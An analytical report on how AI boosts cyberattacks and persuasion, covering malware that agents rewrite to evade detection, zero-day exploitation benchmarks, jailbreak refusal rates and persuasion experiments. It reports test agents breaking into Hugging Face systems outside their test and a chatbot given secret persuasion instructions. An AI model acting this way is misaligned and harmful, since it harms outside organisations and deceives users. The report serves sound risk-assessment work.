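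AI can also keep a known attack working for longer. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forced attackers to build new ones. If rebuilding takes little effort, each detection slows the attacker much less. In the expected-harm formula, this raises the chance of success as well as the number of attempts.

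Anthropic concluded that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that the change was in their economics. Attackers still relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, but some also used new flaws. The French-speaking activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and a Chinese-speaking group found unknown flaws in a security product. Like other zero-days, these provided only modest novelty uplift.

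Google's main example was a campaign that collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud computers, then gave an AI coding chatbot written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the system fixed its own errors and changed its internet addresses without an operator. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers considered the campaign important for its speed and independence, not for any new hacking technique. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacks open-source software, but SiliconANGLE and CyberInsider do not name the attacker.

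News accounts also differ on how much autonomy Google had seen. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had observed no fully autonomous attack systems used against real targets. CyberInsider reports the narrower claim that nobody had automated the whole process of finding and exploiting zero-days. That claim is easier to reconcile with Anthropic's cases, in which agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision.

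Attackers' use of autonomous agents has continued to spread since then. On October 30, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described recent intrusions in which agent systems automated most of the work. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of cooperating agents. But more autonomy does not always mean more harm. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic investigated.

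Like Anthropic's biological cases, these investigations have no comparison group. They are strong evidence that AI now carries out much of the work in some real attacks, but much weaker evidence of how many of those attacks would have happened without AI.

### Novices and skilled attackers

Anthropic opens its September findings by claiming that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Data from the banned accounts offer some support. The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference if the number of techniques once separated amateurs from professionals. Technical skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28) and accounted for about 8% of its variation.

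These figures don't show that novices gained as much as experts. They record what people asked the model to do, and a beginner can ask for help with 16 techniques and fail at all of them. The investigators also had no measure of what each person could have done without AI. Skilled attackers may also be better at hiding their activity, so the most capable users may be missing from the data.

Few of the attackers in Anthropic's case studies were clearly novices. The Russian group's methods matched those of an established espionage service. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. The activist built a working scanner and a searchable database of stolen personal information, but it is harder to tell how skilled the activist was, because the model may have supplied much of the skill. This case is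 the report's best evidence that AI can turn a minor attacker into a serious one.

The criminals using Cairn were much less skilled. Sanabria reports that they typed instructions such as "fetch credit cards" and left their own control panels open to the internet, which is how the researchers found them. The agent still broke into some systems, mostly by exploiting basic mistakes such as pages that let anyone upload a harmful file. NorForge could see only users who left their panels open, so its sample leaves out more careful ones. But these cases show that someone who knows almost nothing about hacking can now buy a successful break-in for about $50.

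Beginners in the biology laboratory trial gained much less, partly because a chatbot could only tell them what to do, and they still had to do it by hand over several weeks. A hacking agent carries out the steps itself. An attacker can also afford for it to fail nine times out of ten, because each failure costs about $4 and the agent can move straight on to the next target.

Skilled attackers probably still add more harm than novices. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 skilled attackers each make 40 more attempts a year, and that 20% of these succeed and cause $100,000 in damage each. That adds 8,000 successful attacks and $800 million in damage. If 10,000 novices each make 10 attempts a year, with a 10% success rate and $1,000 in damage per success, they add 10,000 successful attacks and $10 million in damage. Novices would account for more than half of the extra victims but just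 over 1% of the extra damage.

This result depends on novices being limited to weak targets, which may not last. Guru and colleagues found more low- and mid-skill actors using models in live operations during the second half of their study. Experts' tools are also spreading, and a novice who downloads an expert's system gets the expert's planning along with the model's skill. Anthropic found several groups using agent systems that anyone can download for free, and according to SecurityWeek, Google expects others to imitate TeamPCP because some of its malware is publicly available.

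### Why phishing reports did not jump

If AI makes known attacks easier to run, the number of attacks should rise. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) pointed out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that this had not happened with phishing, the crime where a writing tool seems most obviously useful. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks such attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to Freenom ending its free domain name programme. Its counts then stayed roughly stable.

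Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing, because phishing fell sharply when criminals lost a source of free domains but did not jump when they gained a cheap source of fluent text. They acknowledged that criminals might have been slow to adopt the new tools, in which case the increase would come later.

They also cited a 2012 argument by Herley that scammers write implausible messages on purpose. An obviously suspicious email puts off sceptical people, so the scammer spends time only on the few who are likely to pay. If so, better writing could make a scam less profitable by attracting replies from people who will eventually see through it. But this strategy makes sense only while answering replies takes human time. If a model conducts the conversations, doubtful replies take up almost none of the scammer's time, so the scammer can send a more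 convincing first message without this drawback.

Later figures support the objection on the number of attacks, but they also show that this number is a poor guide to losses. In the FBI's internet crime report for 2024, published in 2025, phishing complaints fell from about 299,000 to 193,000, while total reported losses from internet crime rose from $12.5 billion to $16.6 billion. AI did not necessarily cause the increase, since the largest source of losses was investment fraud, which criminals can commit in many ways. Complaints might even fall because phishing has improved, since people don't report messages they never recognise as fake.

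Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that attackers now want help with tasks other than writing phishing messages. The decline in AI-assisted phishing among Anthropic's banned accounts fits the view that writing was never the main obstacle. But Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025, notes that attackers still use language models to write highly personalised messages. Such spear phishing can do more damage without adding much to the total number of attacks.

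Sanabria mentions one criminal group that reportedly made $200 million in six months of 2026, but this doesn't show whether AI was responsible. National loss totals don't show this either, because they combine many kinds of crime and rarely record whether the criminal used a model.

The objection is weaker against agents than against chatbots, because agents do more than write. In the Russian campaign, Anthropic found that AI chose and registered the domain names, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. If writing was a small part of the work, automating the rest should matter more than automating the writing did. Some bottlenecks will remain, such as cost. An agent can register a domain in seconds but still has to pay for it, and phishing became more expensive as well as more laborious when Freenom stopped offering free domains.

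Herley's economics suggests that the size of victims and losses would be a better test than the number of phishing emails. If AI is making marginal targets worth attacking, the typical victim should become smaller, and the median ransom or theft should fall even as successful attacks increase. If AI mainly helps skilled gangs attack the same kinds of victim as before, attacks should increase without victims or losses getting smaller. Insurers and incident response firms could look for either pattern in their own records without knowing which attackers used AI.

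### Open-weight models and the Kimi K3.1 Pro example

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Such models matter more for scale uplift than for novelty uplift because known attacks don't require the most capable model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period covered by its September report. The attackers used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which were good enough to break into many organisations.

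An attacker looking for a new attack gains more from having the best model than one repeating a known attack. The best open-weight models are some months behind those of the leading companies. By the time an open-weight model can find a software flaw, defenders may already have found and patched it using a stronger model. Attackers can then still use the flaw as a known attack on systems that haven't been patched.

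Attackers who download a model also escape the control of the company that made it. Anthropic can ban an account, block a request or warn a victim, but not when someone runs another developer's model on a private computer. Criminals already take steps to avoid being watched. The French-speaking activist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a company's model at the account holder's expense. The owner of a stolen key can cancel it, but an attacker who has downloaded a model doesn't need a key.

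State-backed groups also use AI. According to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, Google observed a China-linked group running an open model inside its victims' cloud systems. This gave the group free computing power and left less of a trail than a commercial model would have. Studies of banned accounts miss such use, so they underestimate the total use of AI in cybercrime by an unknown amount.

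Developers of open-weight models can try to remove dangerous skills before release. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the Chinese company took cyberattack material out of the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement.

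The reduction would do little to limit scale uplift. If an attacker's chances of success matched the test scores, each success would take an average of 1.23 attempts instead of 1.10, an increase of about 12%. An attacker who pays a few dollars per attempt would hardly notice. Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be a large improvement over the previous model, which would need about three attempts per success.

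Removing the material could matter more for a long, difficult operation. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each as hard as the test, and one failure ends it. The chance of completing all ten would fall from about 37% to 12%, a reduction of two-thirds. New attacks are more likely to be like this, because the attacker has no proven method to copy and may get only one chance before defenders notice. The calculation is simplified, since an agent can often retry a failed step and the test doesn't measure success rates against live targets. Still, a modest loss of skill could hinder an ambitious attack while barely affecting a criminal who tries thousands of easy targets.

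Moonshot's measure also may not last. The company published the model's weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anyone with enough data and computing power can now try to train the missing skills back in. If one group succeeds and shares the result, everyone else can download it.

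## AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws

Most of the criminal attacks described so far relied on stolen passwords, phishing or flaws that already had a patch. An organisation that protects its passwords and installs patches promptly can stop many of them. It cannot defend itself in the same way against a zero-day, because there is no patch to install. If AI makes zero-days common, even well-run organisations become easier to break into, and people without state backing may be able to carry out attacks that once required it.

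### Why zero-days were scarce

Finding a useful flaw in widely used software could take an expert weeks or months, and the search often failed. One flaw is also rarely enough for an attack. A modern browser runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker who takes control inside the sandbox needs another flaw to get out of it, and often one more to take over the whole machine. If the software's maker patches any of these flaws, the attack stops working.

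The few organisations that could afford this work were mostly intelligence agencies, the companies that sold to them, and a small number of well-funded gangs. Even states used their zero-days sparingly. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and was discovered in 2010, attracted attention partly because it used four of them.

Attackers have used zero-days sparingly because each use risks revealing the flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working exploit chain costs $1 million and each use has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chain will last 20 uses on average, so each use costs $50,000, which may be worth paying to attack a defence ministry but not a dental practice. If a model can produce an equivalent chain for $1,000, the cost falls to $50 per use. The attacker can then afford to use the chain on thousands of victims at once and lose it within a day,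 because a replacement costs only $1,000.

Most attackers have never needed zero-days, however. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that even state-linked hackers often exploit flaws that victims have failed to patch (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Zero-days that are easier to find would therefore make the most difference to organisations that do install patches, because attackers have few other ways into them.

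### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and on the advice of experts, but it published no scores. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also set up monitors to check Astra's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including in training, and to alert staff to risky actions.

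An incident in July had also interrupted some of Astra's training. OpenAI agents being tested on writing exploits used a previously unknown flaw outside the test and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused certain training runs for two weeks to secure its systems, and did not restart one large run until August 28. Based on later testing, it believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

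No attacker had asked the agents to break into Hugging Face, so the incident fits neither kind of uplift. It does show that models could already use a new flaw against a real company, but they seldom needed to. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a report on official British warnings, notes that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

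On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating when the company released the model two days later.

Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra scored 39% on the new version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, so the perfect score was a poor guide to how it would do with unfamiliar flaws. But during the new test Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, which is closer to the kind of ability the Critical level covers.

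Experts also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that their makers had hardened against attack. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account.

This evidence is impressive but narrower than OpenAI's definition, which refers to "many" hardened critical systems. The definition also requires a model to work without human intervention, but OpenAI claims only that Astra works "without a person guiding each step" in its announcement. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested a wider range of targets with its FrontierCyber benchmark, which uses real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226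 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks in evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were not a reliable guide to how hard the challenges were for models. The zero-days are stronger evidence. Astra found them in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. The database flaw would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. The browser flaw was less serious, because Irregular had switched off the sandbox and an attacker would need another flaw to get past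 it.

Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating, since both of its Critical conditions for cyber concern hardened targets. The two companies may have defined "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have gotten better performance from the model. In either case, OpenAI had good reason to choose the higher rating. If that rating was too high, some customers faced unnecessary restrictions for a few months, whereas rating the model too low could have given criminals working zero-days.

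The rating affected who could use the model's full abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would have them at first, and that OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later. The main protection against misuse by everyone else is the model's refusals. When OpenAI tested these with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attacker would also have to get past separate classifiers, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

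### The British government's hardest test

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The designers of its earlier ranges planted a weak route for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports UK AISI's first results from a range without a planted route. The table also includes the results UK AISI published in the spring for two earlier ranges.

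| Range | Network | Planted route | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and undefended | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Built to many standard defensive practices | No | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, but both Astra models solved it the first time it was used. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a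 median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Both models formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute sees the results as support for OpenAI's rating, particularly for the condition on devising and carrying out a new attack from a high-level goal. But these attacks were new only in a limited sense, because every network has its own layout and mistakes, so any attack on one with no planted route has to be new in its details. Skilled human intruders do the same kind of work whenever they enter an unfamiliar network. A network can also be open to attack without any unknown software flaw, for example through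 careless settings. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can plan and complete a whole attack than that it can find zero-days. Irregular's tests are more informative about finding zero-days.

UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. The range had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold, and a mistake in the setup gave them more access to internal systems than the designers had intended. Because all the runs used the same network, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts show that it is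 reliable on that network but do not show that it would succeed against different companies.

The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these limits. Fifteen hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines, and Irregular found almost no difference in evasion between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Avoiding detection may therefore be the next bottleneck, at least against organisations with staff on duty at night. UK AISI nevertheless describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves the range may be capable of more than the range tests.

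The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes at length. The agency warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those below its recommended standards. It said defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. It told organisations to assume that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is out of date.

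### Whether abundant zero-days count as novelty

Each zero-day gives modest novelty uplift because the flaw is new, but most flaws belong to familiar types. The database flaw Astra found was a memory-corruption bug, a type programmers have known about for decades. An attacker who used it could read, alter or steal data, as intruders did long before AI.

Some people argue that the two kinds of uplift merge when zero-days become easy to obtain. Suppose a novice tells an agent to break into a hospital, and the agent finds an unknown flaw in the hospital's firewall and writes an exploit for it. Nobody could have carried out that attack the day before, which sounds like novelty uplift. The novice has also gained an ability that previously belonged mostly to states, which is scale uplift. A developer that tests only whether its model helps experts find new flaws and whether it helps novices run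 known attacks could miss the case of a novice exploiting a new flaw.

The hospital case is better classified as scale uplift. States have been able to break into hospitals with zero-days for many years, and AI changes who can do it and how often. Calling every such attack novel because the flaw is new would make the distinction between novelty and scale uplift nearly useless in cybersecurity, since new flaws appear every day.

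A large enough supply of zero-days could, however, make possible an attack that nobody could carry out before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region's electricity supply collapses only if an attacker disables at least 30 of its 40 power companies on the same day. If each break-in has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of reaching 30 is practically zero. At 50% it is about 0.1%, and at 80% it is about 84%. The regional collapse would be new even though each break-in would be of a known type, so its term in the expected-harm formula would no longer be zero. The independence assumption favors the defenders, because companies often use the same software, and one flaw could let an attacker into many of them.

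The exception applies mainly to states and other well-organised groups. Disabling 30 companies at once requires planning, knowledge of electricity networks, and keeping access to the first victims while breaking into the rest. A novice with the same supply of flaws is more likely to use them one at a time for money. So abundant zero-days would give criminals mostly scale uplift, and states both scale uplift and some novelty uplift.

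So far, investigators in Britain have seen only scale uplift. Launching the annual report of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on November 3, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the risk is growing because attackers can now find and exploit old flaws on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited was new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks will increase, but that attackers' goals will change little.

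These observations provide little evidence about what happens when more attackers have a model as capable as Astra. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking tools used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. These attackers mostly couldn't get the strongest models, or were limited by the models' safeguards against hacking. Cheap zero-days can hardly show up in the figures until criminals have models that can find them.

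The NCSC expects open models to have cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, because UK AISI has reported that open models trail the best ones by four to six months. Astra was released in September, so a lag of that length would end between January and March. But UK AISI cautioned earlier in 2026 that the narrowing gap it had measured did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in ability.

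### When both sides search for flaws

The main argument for expecting the effect to be temporary is that defenders can use the same models. Whenever they find and patch a flaw first, attackers lose a potential zero-day. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when both sides invest more in the same contest, whereas earlier writers had mostly asked whether a particular technology helps attackers or defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that in some cases, including the search for software flaws, growing investment helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

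A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search independently and each find the same share *p* of them. Defenders miss a share 1 − *p* of the 100*p* flaws that attackers find, so attackers can use 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws against a fully patched system. The table gives the results to the nearest whole flaw.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable against a system that gets every patch at once | Usable against a system that never gets patches |
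|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

When attackers and defenders each find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can still use nearly everything they discover. As both improve, the number of usable flaws rises until each side finds half of all flaws, then falls because defenders have already patched most of what attackers find. On this account, making flaws easier to find is dangerous before that point and helps defenders after it.

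Even in the later stage, at 99%, attackers have an average of one usable flaw left and a 63% chance of having at least one. These figures are the same as at 1%, so in this model zero-days would become scarce again without disappearing. In real software, programmers also keep adding new flaws with new code, so neither side ever finishes searching. Defenders have a clear advantage with new code because they can test it before release, when attackers usually cannot see it.

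Attackers and defenders who use the same model may also tend to find the same flaws, contrary to the assumption of independence. If so, the outcome depends mainly on who searches first. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access to the strongest models, as OpenAI has tried to do with Astra. If open models catch up in four to six months, defenders have about that long to find the flaws, write patches and install them.

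It is hard to tell how far along this curve software is today. Martin reports that major companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand fixes in one month. Project DROMOS, a British government trial that used AI to search the government's own networks, found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. Defenders are finding many flaws, but these figures don't measure how many remain. If few were left, the same search effort should start to find fewer, but in the reports so far the number is still climbing.

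### Patching speed

The table's last column describes a system that never gets patches. The number of usable flaws rises throughout, because the flaws that defenders find are never fixed on that system. Most real systems fall between the two columns, closer to one or the other depending on how quickly their owners install patches.

The record numbers of fixes measure how quickly software makers write patches, but not how quickly organisations install them. A patch can temporarily make a slow organisation less safe, because an attacker can often identify the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, then exploit it on machines that still run the old one. Astra's results on known flaws therefore matter as well as its zero-days. If an attacker needs a month to turn a patch into an exploit, an organisation that installs patches after two weeks is protected before the exploit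 appears. If a model does the same work in a day, that organisation is exposed for 13 days after every serious patch. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch systems connected to the internet within hours rather than days, and to disconnect any that do not need to be online.

AI helps more with finding flaws than with installing patches. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely because they can easily tell whether an exploit has worked. If it fails, they can usually try again. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business they are protecting. They also can't clearly tell whether a defence has worked, because an attack it stopped looks the same as one that never came. Chismon concluded that a person still has to weigh each action and answer for it, which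 limits how fast defenders can move.

The NCSC's annual report is more optimistic. It predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who control their own systems and can monitor and change them, but says they will need clear direction and investment to benefit. This is compatible with Chismon's argument if defenders have the better position but are slower to use it. Software makers with good testing may pass the dangerous stage quickly, and users of browsers and phones that update themselves can get most of the benefit. But a hospital cannot patch a scanner that the manufacturer no longer supports, so any flaw that attackers find in it will remain usable until the hospital replaces the scanner or takes it off the network.

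## Persuasion: stronger arguments or more conversations

AI could make persuasion more dangerous in two ways. It could provide novelty uplift by arguing better than any human can and winning over people whom nobody could have won over before. Even if it argued no better than an ordinary canvasser, it could provide scale uplift by talking to millions of people at little cost. A million 15-minute conversations take 250,000 hours, about a year's work for 140 full-time staff. A state can already hire that many people, so AI would mainly let smaller groups run such a campaign and let states run much larger ones.

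Persuasion causes a catastrophe only through what people do afterwards. A superhuman persuader might need to convince only a few people, such as officials who control weapons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that AI systems with harmful goals of their own might persuade their auditors. An ordinary persuader would have to change many minds, for example to bring a dangerous government to power or to stop people from taking a vaccine during a pandemic.

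Many researchers doubt that either would happen. Most people pay little attention to politics and already have opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI does not obviously change this. Opponents can use the same models, so rival campaigns may partly cancel each other out. Changing someone's answer to a survey question about policy is also much easier than getting that person to do something dangerous.

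### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether AI argues better than people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model without being told which, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

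The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the randomly recruited workers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the proposals that everyone argued for. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

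| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
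| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, and no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

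The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI's increase was more than three times as large. The stakes were very low, since participants could give away at most £1.

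The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, but it held among people as well as models. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart, so a dishonest campaign would lose little persuasiveness by inventing facts.

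This is weaker evidence of novelty uplift than the headline result suggests. The AI did what a good debater does but got through more material in the same time. The experiment's rules also barred the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a real campaign's staff could do. The contests were between strangers and in writing, where speed helps most. An AI model that moves opinion by 13 points where a champion manages 10 is a better persuader, but it does not clearly make a new kind of attack possible. An average across online volunteers also cannot show what a model could do with weeks to work on one official.

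*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least, so an attacker's choice of model affects how persuasive the messages are.

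### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to whoever the researchers assigned. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, when participants were used to the service, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

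One group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks. A second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The third group also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

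| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert chatbot seldom got a chance to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations. After five weeks only a third of its users had seen the subject mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even so, 40% of users never saw a mention, and that share would have been higher without the change.

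Rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users whose conversations offered more chances to raise the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose conversations offered few, but they did not change their minds more.

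Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a covert argument could be weeks old by the final survey. For people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths that of the open conversation. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and people who discuss economics just before a survey may differ from other participants.

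Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but more users would notice the bias.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the instructions were restrained and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. But it also made persuasion easier. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, the subject comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. The effect would probably be smaller on abortion or immigration, where opinions are firmer and conversations rarer.

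### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated the policy proposals, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

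Effects decay less over a few weeks. In a separate test before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60% remained. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but finds no evidence that AI could strengthen them. If this holds more widely, it is mildly reassuring about radicalisation, which depends on making people more certain.

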